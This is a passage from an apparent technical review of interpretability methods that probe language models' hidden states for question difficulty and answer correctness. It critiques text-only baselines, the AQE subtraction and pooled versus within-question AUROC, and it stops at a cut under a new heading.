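Steering can test whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes. Lugoloobi and Russell added the weights of a difficulty probe, scaled by a factor between −3 and +3, to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as it answered MATH500 questions. Negative factors, which push towards "easy", raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, most clearly at −3. Positive factors lowered accuracy on medium and hard questions, except for a gain on hard ones at +1. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which found that several languages share a subspace for difficulty, cites this experiment as evidence that difficulty has a causal role.

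The steering result is weak evidence, because the unsteered model often wasn't answering the questions. In the example that Lugoloobi and Russell print, it repeats the word "legitim" until it reaches the length limit, and it does the same when steered at +3. At −3 it writes some code and gives the correct answer, 64. Lugoloobi and Russell report a similar pattern on most questions, with shorter outputs and more code at −3. A model stuck in a loop scores zero, so anything that breaks the loop will raise its accuracy, whether or not it changes the model's internal estimate of the problem's difficulty.

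The two directions had mostly opposite effects, which counts against the idea that steering in any direction would have helped. But the "easy" direction could also point towards fluent text or code. Useful controls would be to add random vectors of the same length and to count only the questions on which the unsteered model finished its answer. The test also covered only one model, and Lugoloobi and Russell acknowledge that the effect may be specific to it.

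Steering can also fail when a probe is accurate. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle that requires searching for a solution and backtracking from dead ends. By the end of the reasoning, linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. Yet none of the directions the researchers found consistently improved the model's reasoning, even when they optimised the direction to make correct answers more likely.

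### Predicting correctness before there is an answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on correctness, but with hidden states from before the answer. They gave six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters a set of trivia questions, recorded the hidden state h at each question's last token, and then let the model answer with random sampling switched off. Their probe uses the difference between two averages:

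w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ_right and μ_wrong are the average hidden states for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly, and μ is the midpoint between them. They learned w from TriviaQA, a broad trivia collection, and applied it unchanged to five other sets. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on vectors from a separate text-embedding model, which encodes the question's wording but not the hidden states of the model under study. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

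| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Single arithmetic operations | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text predictor did slightly better on trivia for most models, but the hidden-state direction carried over far better to most of the other datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own competence that is not in the wording alone.

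They describe the failure on GSM8K as a failure on mathematical reasoning. But the direction works well on questions such as "What is 531 times 955?", so it seems to work on one-step questions and fail on multi-step word problems. Correctness on GSM8K is still partly readable. Directions trained on GSM8K itself classified about 66% of cases correctly, against 50% for the trivia direction. Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that probes trained on harder mathematics problems reached an AUROC of about 0.7 on GSM8K in six of seven model settings.

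Such a probe reads the model's hidden state before there is an answer. If the model attempted the question many times, the same state would precede every attempt, so it could not distinguish the attempts that succeed from those that fail. The state can therefore carry information only about p in the earlier formula Y = p + (Y − p), where p is the model's success rate on the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built a difficulty probe in this sense, although they trained it on correctness labels.

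Their examples fit this reading. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. The question about A. A. Milne also scored high, although the model's answer was off by ten years. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" tended to score lowest, below those it answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also captures confidence. This is compatible with the difficulty reading, since confidence is justified on questions that a model usually gets right.

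These results show that on trivia, a probe can predict correctness from difficulty alone with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, before the model has written a word. If a probe trained on hidden states from after the answer scores 0.8 on similar questions, that score is not evidence that the probe detects anything about the answer.

### Comparing directions

One way to test whether two probes detect the same thing is to measure the angle between their weight vectors. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions from their smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular, except for the pair learned from cities and notable people. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes each direction from 50 labelled examples. It also found near-perpendicular directions for different tasks, and argues that this explains why correctness probes often fail to transfer.

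The angle can mislead, though. Suppose that one entry of the hidden state carries difficulty and another entry is an exact copy of it. A probe that reads only the first entry and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular weights, yet they give every question the same score. In general, the correlation between two probes' scores is

r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their entries vary together. This equals the cosine of the angle only in special cases, such as when the entries are uncorrelated and vary equally. A difficulty probe and a correctness probe can therefore be perpendicular and still read the same signal. It is safer to compare their scores on the same questions, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did when they correlated the own-success predictions with human difficulty.

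*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) studies answers that the model has already processed. It subtracts the hidden state for a wrong answer from the hidden state for a right answer to the same question. This cancels anything that the question adds equally to both, including its difficulty. The method then estimates one direction for whether the answer is correct and another for whether the model judges it to be correct.

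### Looking for a reaction time

The confound in the 2013 brain study depended on a slow signal, which a language model does not have within a single forward pass (the computation that takes a token through all the layers). Every token goes through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard, and a hidden state is a snapshot that does not grow with time spent. The confound therefore can't arise in the same way, but hidden states do contain information about difficulty, as the probes above show. Researchers might still want an easily obtained measurement for each item that they can use as neuroscientists use reaction time.

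The length of a model's written reasoning is the closest candidate for a counterpart to human response time, because a model performs more computation when it writes more tokens. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites earlier work in which reasoning length correlated with human response times on seven kinds of task, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.89. Some of this could be because longer questions take longer to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), item length alone correlated with human response time at 0.67, but the relation between GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning length and human response time remained highly significant after controlling for prompt length.

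The match can extend to fine details. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that carrying a digit slowed people significantly when sums appeared as numerals but not when they appeared as words, and GPT-OSS-120B followed this pattern more closely than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which tested invented words, found no general correspondence between reasoning length and human response time, though OpenAI's o4-mini showed a positive relation.

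One drawback of using reasoning length as a control is that it may track how hard a problem is for people rather than for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems that people find hard, even when it solves them reliably. Regressing out length could therefore remove human difficulty and leave much of the model's own difficulty in place.

Another candidate is the spread of the next-token distribution, which researchers usually measure by its entropy:

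H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability the model gives to each. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as more tokens become plausible. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared entropy with other measures on two sets of mathematics problems, defining a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that failed to solve it. Average token entropy correlated with difficulty at 0.26 and 0.24, compared with 0.49 and 0.57 for solution length. Disagreement between a model's answers to seven reworded versions of a problem did about as well as length, at 0.56 and 0.53.

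When Bao and colleagues looked only at problems the model had answered correctly, length still correlated with difficulty at 0.59 and 0.48, while entropy's correlation fell to 0.13 and 0.15. So restricting an analysis to correct answers does not remove difficulty as a confound in models, and the same is true of correct trials in people.

The layer at which an answer settles is a third candidate, and the only one that describes what happens inside a single forward pass. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, applied the model's final output step to every layer's hidden state to get a provisional prediction at each layer. They then identified the layer from which the right answer stays ahead of a given wrong one. Models generally settled later when the wrong answer was tempting, as Chicago is for the capital of Illinois. Measures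 of how predictions changed across layers also improved predictions of human behaviour, including response times, beyond what the final output alone achieved.

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, turned this into a score for each word that a person reads. Let s_i be the word's surprisal at layer i, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that layer i's provisional prediction gives to the word. In a model with L layers, the resolution depth is

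D = Σ v_i |s_i − s_(i−1)| / Σ |s_i − s_(i−1)|, with v_i = (i − ½) / L

D is the average depth at which a word's surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change. In a four-layer model, a word with surprisals of 8, 4, 2, 2, 2 from the input to the last layer has D = 0.21, while a word with surprisals of 8, 8, 8, 4, 2 has D = 0.71. Both words end with the same surprisal, but the second word's surprisal falls in later layers.

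Riccio and Maturo found that people read late-settling words more slowly than equally surprising words that settle early. The effect was small, adding about a third as much predictive gain as entropy, and it varied across the eight reading datasets. When they treated those datasets as a sample from a wider population, the average gain was not distinguishable from zero. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a stronger result for a vision model. The layer at which the model solved a trial correlated with average human reaction time at 0.80, but at only 0.16 after controlling for the model's confidence.

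None of these stand-ins is as good as the success rate, which researchers can estimate by sampling. The stand-ins are most useful when sampling would take too much compute, or as nuisance variables to control for. For example, a probe applied at the end of a written solution might detect the solution's length. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) guards against this by removing solution length from both the hidden states and the difficulty scores before fitting a probe.

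### What is easier in a model

Ivanova and colleagues note that the method the two fields share can also run in reverse. An encoder predicts the activity from the features, which shows how much of the activity each feature explains. This could help with difficulty, because truth and difficulty may be equally easy to decode even when one explains far more of the variation in the hidden states. Ivanova and colleagues warn that a richer set of features tends to fit better anyway, so the comparison has to be fair.

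They add that "decoding from the retina" can also happen between layers, since a powerful enough probe may read from an early layer whatever is decodable from a late one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that correctness was hard to predict from early layers and that performance levelled off around the middle of the model. This shows where the information becomes easy for a linear probe to read, but the information may first appear earlier.

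Recording is much easier in a model than in a brain. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says researchers have "perfect access" to every artificial neuron, and the same input gives essentially the same hidden state each time. This lack of noise also makes small confounds easier to decode. In the brain-imaging example, a difference of 1 unit in the invented voxel, with noise of 2 units, gave 60% accuracy. With noise of 0.1 units, the same difference would give more than 99.9%.

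Researchers can also run an almost unlimited number of trials on a language model, but more trials don't produce more questions with human difficulty scores. Getting those scores still requires many people to take the test.

Researchers can also intervene more precisely on a language model, changing one direction at one layer and rerunning the model on the same input. Ivanova and colleagues note that causal manipulations of the brain are typically cruder. But an intervention does not locate the mechanism. In their example, removing information about parts of speech from an early layer harms the model even if the layers that process it come much later. Removing information about difficulty could likewise lower accuracy without showing where or how the model uses it.

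## Baselines: how much can be predicted without reading the model

A language model computes its hidden states from the words of the question, and those words alone may indicate how hard the question is. To test this, researchers train a second predictor on the same labels as the probe but give it only the text. If this text-only baseline does nearly as well, the probe's score is little evidence about the model's inner state, because similar predictions can be made without looking inside the model. On trivia questions, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a text-embedding model predicted correctness slightly better than the hidden states did for most of the models.

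Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, counts a probe's result as evidence about the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline by more than noise. Kazei gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and compared probes with four baselines. One baseline's inputs included a label for the kind of question: a well-known fact (the model got 62% right), an obscure fact (33%), or an event after the model's training data ends (19%). The label is therefore a rough measure of difficulty.

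The correctness probe beat the best baseline by only 2.4 percentage points. The comparison also slightly favoured the probe, because Kazei picked the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines. A probe that predicted whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer had a larger margin of 7.4 points. Kazei argues that this is because the model's own processing determines whether it refuses, so its late hidden states must carry that information, whereas correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent.

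### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, turn the comparison into a measure of how much of a probe's score comes from the question. The calculation has four steps:

1. They ask LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a set of factual questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
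2. They record the hidden state at the point where the answer is about to begin, and train a probe to predict whether the answer will be right. This probe is a three-layer neural network, so it can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss.
3. They give the same questions to sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns a text into a vector. They train a second network of the same design on these vectors to predict whether LLaMA will be right. Its score is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE).
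4. They subtract the AQE from the probe's score and attribute the remainder to information about the model itself.

The method assumes that sBERT captures simple features of a question, such as its topic and format, about as well as LLaMA does. It also assumes that sBERT encodes too little knowledge about the world for that knowledge to help.

The table gives AUROCs for three datasets. ParaRel and Mintaka contain questions with short factual answers, and Explain contains prompts to describe a person, place or work. In the "separate domains" rows, the test questions come from subject areas not used in training. The "separate domains" row for Mintaka also excludes yes/no and numerical questions.

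| Dataset | Text only | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, separate domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, separate domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, separate domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

On the original ParaRel, a small encoder without access to LLaMA's hidden states performed almost as well as the probe. When the training and test data came from separate domains, the encoder fell almost to chance, so most of its success must have come from recognising the subject area. The probe's score also fell, by 0.185, which suggests that it too had relied on the subject area. But both drops could be partly due to testing each predictor on unfamiliar material.

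When Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word, the probabilities of its leading candidates for the first token predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.692 on the original ParaRel and 0.731 with separate domains. This simpler measurement scored lower than the probe on the original but higher with separate domains.

### Three shortcuts in the questions

Seo and colleagues identify three main ways in which a question can give away whether the model will be marked right.

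Some answer keys are incomplete. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If this happens often with questions about people's fields of work, those questions will have a low measured success rate without being hard, and a predictor can learn to predict "wrong" whenever it sees one.

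Subject area is another shortcut for predicting whether a model will answer correctly. LLaMA's success rate in many ParaRel domains is close to 0 or 1, so the domain alone is often enough to predict the result. But a model that is weak on history might still answer many questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly, and a predictor that relies on the domain would wrongly predict failure on those questions.

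The question's format also matters, because a guess at a yes/no question has an even chance of being right. On Mintaka, LLaMA answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly but 40% of questions that asked for a number.

Seo and colleagues treat complexity as a separate shortcut and expect it to matter little, since questions within one dataset tend to be similarly complex. That may be true if complexity means the number of steps required. But subject area and format both predict the model's success rate, so a predictor that uses them is using information about how difficult the questions are for that model.

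### Problems with the subtraction

The subtraction is wrong because AUROCs don't add up. If they did, two useless predictors, each scoring 0.5, would together score a perfect 1.

How much a signal adds also depends on how good the baseline already is. Suppose that the question provides one signal about correctness and the model's own knowledge provides another. Suppose too that the two signals vary independently among right answers and among wrong ones, and that each follows bell curves of equal width. Then

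z(both)² = z(text)² + z(own)², where z = Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Take an own-knowledge signal that would score 0.70 by itself:

| Text-only AUROC | AUROC with both signals | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The same signal seems five times as large against the weakest baseline as against the strongest.

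This affects how we should read the ParaRel result. The difference doubled when the domains were separate, and Seo and colleagues infer that the probe uses more model-side information when the question is less informative. But if we put their scores into the formula, the own-knowledge signal alone would score 0.78 on the original data and 0.69 with separate domains, so it would have weakened while the difference grew. The formula's assumptions are too idealised for these to be good estimates, but they do show that a larger difference need not mean a stronger signal.

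A small encoder may also miss information in the question. For example, sBERT's embeddings might not capture that one singer is famous and another obscure. The subtraction would then count this difference as part of LLaMA's "self-awareness", even though any well-read person could supply it without access to the model.

The baseline does use some information about LLaMA, although Seo and colleagues say it uses none. They train it on thousands of LLaMA's right and wrong answers, from which it can learn that LLaMA is weak on history.

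Some of the published figures are inconsistent and need checking before use. sBERT's AUROC on HotpotQA, another question set, is 0.701 in one table and 0.684 in another. The second value matches the one for a different dataset, HaluEval, and the shares of right and wrong answers printed above it add up to 105%. The probe's advantage on HotpotQA is 0.104 if the first value is right and 0.122 if the second is. The paper also gives the advantage on Mintaka as 0.085, but its scores imply 0.104.

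### Baselines for hallucination detectors

A hallucination detector flags false statements that a model presents as fact. Its input usually includes an answer as well as a question, so the wording of the answer can also reveal the label. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets. Four of these datasets put a correct answer and a false one into the prompt, so a probe could respond to differences in their phrasing.

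Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text baseline measures how similar the false answer's vocabulary is to that of the reference answer. It uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. On HaluEval, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to hidden states. DRIFT, their own probe, scored 0.96 on the same dataset. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

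DRIFT's fall to 0.62 is stronger evidence than the text baseline's score of 0.98. The baseline uses the reference answer, which no real detector has. Its score shows that true and false answers are worded differently, but not that DRIFT relied on the difference. The fall suggests that DRIFT did rely on something in the supplied answers, although judging a supplied answer is also a different task from judging one's own.

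The other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contain answers that models wrote freely. DRIFT and an older linear probe, SAPLMA, both did no better than chance on RAGTruth but reached 0.91 on HaluBench. That is either 0.14 or about 0.41 above the text baseline, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu give the baseline's HaluBench score as 0.77 in their results table and about 0.50 in a diagram. Neither baseline score comes from a text classifier trained on the same labels as the probes, which would be the fairer comparison.

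Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, compared four detectors on two compressed models with about three billion parameters each. The simplest detector measures the overlap in wording between the model's main answer and five other answers it generates to the same question. On Llama-3.2-3B, it had the highest AUROC, 0.836, while the others scored between 0.69 and 0.72. On Qwen2.5-3B, it came third, but all four scored between 0.86 and 0.89.

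These rankings are very uncertain because each model answered only 200 trivia questions, of which Llama got 12 right and Qwen got 5. Qwen's AUROC averages over only five right answers, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change it by 0.20. The confidence intervals overlap for both models.

The audit also has limited bearing on probes, since Mittal and Mittal did not test any. Their overlap measure captures how consistently a model answers a question, which is likely to track the model's success rate on it. This makes the measure a useful baseline for a correctness probe, but unlike AQE it isn't text-only, because it requires running the model several times.

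### Length, wording and misleading cues

Some researchers also test individual features of the text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) trained probes to sort 1,128 educational questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank tasks by cognitive demand, from remembering a fact to creating something new. The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

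If higher levels had longer questions, a probe could succeed by detecting length. Raimondi and Gabbrielli tested for a difference in length, obtained p = 0.053, and concluded that length was approximately balanced. But this result is mild evidence for a difference, because if the levels did not differ in length, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise only 5.3% of the time. Even a much higher p-value would not establish balance, because a test can miss a real difference.

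To establish that length is balanced across the levels, they would need to show that any difference is too small to matter. It probably is. If they used the standard test for comparing several averages, a p-value of 0.053 with this many questions implies that the levels account for only about 1% of the variation in length. Training the same classifier on length alone would be a more direct check, and it follows what Görgen and colleagues recommend for brain data.

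Wording is a bigger concern, since verbs such as "define" and "design" are clues to the level. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's TF-IDF classifier reached 73% and their sentence-embedding classifier 62%, both well below the probes. If they had run only the sentence encoder, as AQE does, they would have underestimated how well the text predicts the level by 11 points.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) went further and tested their predictors on questions with misleading wording. They predicted what a request requires rather than its difficulty: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any processing, and whether it changes something in the world. They trained linear probes for four models, along with three text-only baselines, on the same 1,600 requests. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right, which would happen 12.5% of the time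 by guessing.

On ordinary test requests, the probes were right 92.5–94.8% of the time and the baselines 83.3–86.0%. Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests, each with a cue that points to the wrong label. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests looking up live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. On this set, the probes were right 58–62% of the time and the baselines 36–39%.

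This test gives better evidence than a margin on ordinary questions, because it breaks the link the baselines had learned between wording and label. The probes' lead over the best baseline grew to at least 19 points. But the probes' own scores fell by more than 30 points, so they must have depended partly on the same cues. None of the baselines was a strong text model. Two only counted words or short strings of characters, and the third was a fixed sentence encoder, which might have done better if Choo and colleagues had trained it further on the task.

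Researchers could apply the same design to difficulty by collecting questions that look easy but that the model usually gets wrong, and questions that look obscure but that it usually gets right. A probe that still predicted the outcome on these questions would be using more than their appearance.

### When the probe and the baseline tie

In all of these comparisons, the probe could tie with the text-only baseline even if the model represents difficulty. The model may infer how difficult a question is from its text, much as a teacher does when setting an exam, in which case the probe and the baseline would both detect real differences in difficulty. Similarly, word counts can tell French from English almost perfectly, but this isn't evidence that language models fail to represent which language they are reading.

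Before the model starts its answer, its hidden state depends only on the prompt and the model's fixed weights. A capable enough reader could therefore work out from the prompt anything the state reveals about difficulty, if only by running a copy of the model. A probe can never beat every possible text reader, so its margin depends on which reader the researchers chose for comparison. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a 2026 study of models that reuse their layers, hidden states beat a TF-IDF classifier but not every reader of the visible text.

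If a baseline that doesn't read the model predicts its success as well as a probe does, the probe's score is not evidence that the hidden state contains more about the model's chance of success than an outsider could predict. The hidden state may still encode that chance. Suppose LLaMA usually fails on history questions. Its hidden state might encode that its answer will probably be wrong, or it might encode only that the question is about history, with the probe learning from the labels that LLaMA usually fails on such questions. The probe would score the same in both cases.

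Two predictors can also get the same score while using different information. If the text and the hidden states each gave an AUROC of 0.70 through independent signals, the formula above implies that a predictor using both would reach 0.77. Subtracting one score from the other would give zero, even though the hidden states add information. A more informative test is whether adding the hidden states improves the text-only baseline.

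In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden differences of this kind using much stronger external predictors. To predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, they trained probes on its own hidden states, on the hidden states of other language models reading the same question, and on vectors from an eight-billion-parameter embedding model. On the full TriviaQA test set, probes on a model's own states scored between 0.010 lower and 0.018 higher than the best probe on another model's states.

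This could mean that all the models encode the same public facts about difficulty. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so signs of whether another model knows the answer would also predict the target's success. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the target's own states predicted its success better than the other model's states did by 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA, but no better on MATH, a set of competition problems.

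The size of that advantage is hard to interpret. On these questions the other model is right exactly when the target is wrong, so any information it holds about its own success favors the wrong prediction and lowers its score. Still, this could lower the score only if models do hold information about their own success.

A large margin over the baseline is also hard to interpret. Kazei found that on PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular subjects, the correctness probe beat the best text-only baseline by about 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei notes that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions that it tends to get confidently wrong, which may have taught it to detect gaps in its knowledge. A baseline with more factual knowledge might close some of the margin by identifying which subjects are famous. Even if it closed none of the margin,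 a probe on a state from before the answer can detect only how difficult the question is for Llama, which the hidden state reveals better than the text does.

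## Matched comparisons: holding the question fixed

Researchers can also control difficulty by choosing which items to compare. Matching pairs each item that has one label with an equally difficult item that has the other, so difficulty can't separate the two labels. Counterbalancing creates the same balance across a whole experiment by making each label occur equally often at each level of the nuisance variable.

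In a brain-imaging example from Hebart's *Design of MVPA Studies*, people choose between "up" and "down" and report their choice with a left or right button. If "up" always means the left button, a decoder for the choice may be decoding the finger movement instead. Hebart suggests adding a cue that tells people which of two rules applies, so that each choice goes with each button equally often. If the design can't be balanced this way, researchers can decode separately at each level of the confound and average the accuracies. Hebart warns that this is less sensitive than a single analysis of all the data, and hard to apply to a confound that varies continuously, as most measures of difficulty do.

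### Matching by category or level

Probe researchers can do the same by comparing questions within one category. Kazei did this for the correctness probe that beat the best text-only baseline by 2.4 percentage points overall. The probe led by 3.0 points on well-known facts and trailed by 2.5 on obscure ones. Accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between rounds of cross-validation, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

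*Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports a more favourable result on MATH, whose problems come in five levels of difficulty. For three models, it compares a correctness probe with a judge score based on the probability of the answer "yes". The probe had the higher AUROC in all 15 combinations of model and level, by 0.021 to 0.188.

Such categories match questions only roughly. MATH's difficulty levels are the dataset's own labels, and two problems at the same level can have very different success rates for a particular model. A probe could therefore still beat chance within a level by detecting which problems are harder for the model.

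The strictest match available compares a right and a wrong answer by the same model to the same question. The model's success rate p on the question is then the same for both answers, so only the second term in the earlier formula Y = p + (Y − p) can differ between them.

### Two kinds of pair in one score

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones in pairs. When a model answers each question several times, some of these pairs come from the same question and the rest from different questions. Call the numbers of pairs N_same and N_diff, and the shares ordered correctly A_same and A_diff. The number of correctly ordered pairs is N_same·A_same + N_diff·A_diff, so the usual pooled score is

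AUROC_pooled = (N_same·A_same + N_diff·A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate the problem with two questions that a model answers ten times each. It gets the easy question right nine times and the hard one right once. A score that depends only on the question gives 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one. With ten right and ten wrong answers in total, there are 100 pairs:

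| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Share ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | 0.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | 0.5 |
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | 1 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | 0 |

The 18 same-question pairs are all ties, so A_same is 0.5. Of the 82 different-question pairs, 81 are in the right order, so A_diff is 81/82, or about 0.99. The pooled AUROC is (9 + 81)/100 = 0.90, even though the score is always the same for right and wrong answers to the same question.

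Same-question pairs make up a smaller share of the pool as the number of questions grows. If n questions get the same number of attempts each, the share is at most 1/n, and it is lower if success rates vary between questions. With 500 questions, it is at most 0.2%. More attempts per question don't raise this share, because they multiply the numbers of same-question and different-question pairs by the same factor.

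Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that the standard design has only one attempt per problem, so it has no same-question pairs. Even a perfect AUROC then can't show by itself that a probe detects anything about the particular attempt.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance in agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. More than 99.93% of the pairs of runs differed in task or model. A predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, but exactly 0.5 among runs of the same task by the same model.

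### Token certainty within and between questions

Zhou and colleagues applied the split to token certainty, which measures how strongly a model favours its leading candidates for the next token. This is an output signal and, unlike a probe, can be computed from the model's predictions without training. They tested five models on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of advanced science questions.

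One of their four measures is the logit gap. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The logit gap is the difference between the highest logit and the twentieth highest, averaged over all the tokens in a response. On average across models and datasets, it gave these results:

| Pairs compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same question | 0.583 |
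| Different questions | 0.801 |
| All pairs | 0.799 |

Different-question pairs made up 99.05% of the total, so the pooled score is almost the same as the different-question score. The different-question score was higher than the same-question score for all four measures, in every model and every dataset. With GPT-OSS-20B, the logit gap scored only 0.526 on same-question pairs.

The split shows how well a score works when difficulty can't help. The gap between 0.801 and 0.583 doesn't measure how much of the signal is difficulty, because answers to different questions also differ in how each attempt went, and information about the attempt can help order those pairs too.

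The same-question score also depends on how questions are weighted. The 0.583 score weights every pair equally, so a question with five right and five wrong answers (25 pairs) counts more than one with a nine-to-one split (nine pairs). When Zhou and colleagues gave each question equal weight, the score rose to 0.615.

They also checked whether the comparison was fair to the same-question score, which can use only questions with both right and wrong answers. The other score also covers questions that the model always or never gets right, which may be easier to tell apart. They measured how often the question with the higher success rate also had the higher average certainty. This fell from 0.740 on all questions to 0.666 on the mixed ones, and the remaining lead over the same-question score of 0.615 was no longer distinguishable from zero. Part of certainty's apparent strength at ranking questions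 therefore comes from those the model always or never gets right.

Difficulty and correctness also become detectable at different points in the response. Certainty over the opening tokens helped to rank questions by success rate, and the ranking improved little after about 1,000 tokens. Certainty over those opening tokens was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Certainty became better at separating them towards the end of the response, where the model settles on an answer.

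Both signals have practical uses. Zhou and colleagues used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many responses to generate for each question, and certainty over the last 500 to weight each response's vote on the final answer. This method reached 79.54% accuracy with 17.6% of the tokens needed for a simple majority vote over 256 responses, which reached 78.71%. The reduction in tokens came entirely from the early signal, which mostly reflects difficulty.

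In the agent study, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs early saved resources only if the monitor's same-task AUROC was about 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

### Probes on answers to the same question

Probes on hidden states often show a similar drop. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of a model's reasoning, just before its final answer. They tested the probe on four sets of factual questions, with ten responses per question. Within questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. The within-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the overall AUROC, depending on the dataset.

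Within questions, the probe also did no better than answer frequency, which scores each answer by how often the model gives it. Picking the response with the highest probe score worked about as well as majority voting. A probe that detected only how typical an answer is could produce the same result.

Earlier in a response, the within-question signal can disappear. Bulut notes that published probes predict correctness with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, some from only the first four tokens of reasoning. He rebuilt one such probe as closely as he could and tested it on questions with several attempts each. After four tokens, its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its within-question AUROC was 0.496. The within-question AUROC was also indistinguishable from chance at the nine other points he tested.

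The hidden states may still contain information about the attempt. If nearly all the right–wrong pairs in the training data come from different questions, a probe can fit its labels well by learning difficulty and largely ignoring weaker signals. A fairer test would also train the probe to distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) describes one way to do this for models that generate text by gradually refining it. The method subtracts each problem's average hidden state from the hidden state of every attempt at that problem. The probe's direction is then the difference between the average for successful attempts and the average for failed ones. Like the paired subtraction described earlier, this removes the problem's difficulty. When Bulut trained a probe to separate successful from failed attempts at the same problem, the average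 effect was small and came mostly from three problems that the model rarely failed.

### A signal that survives matching

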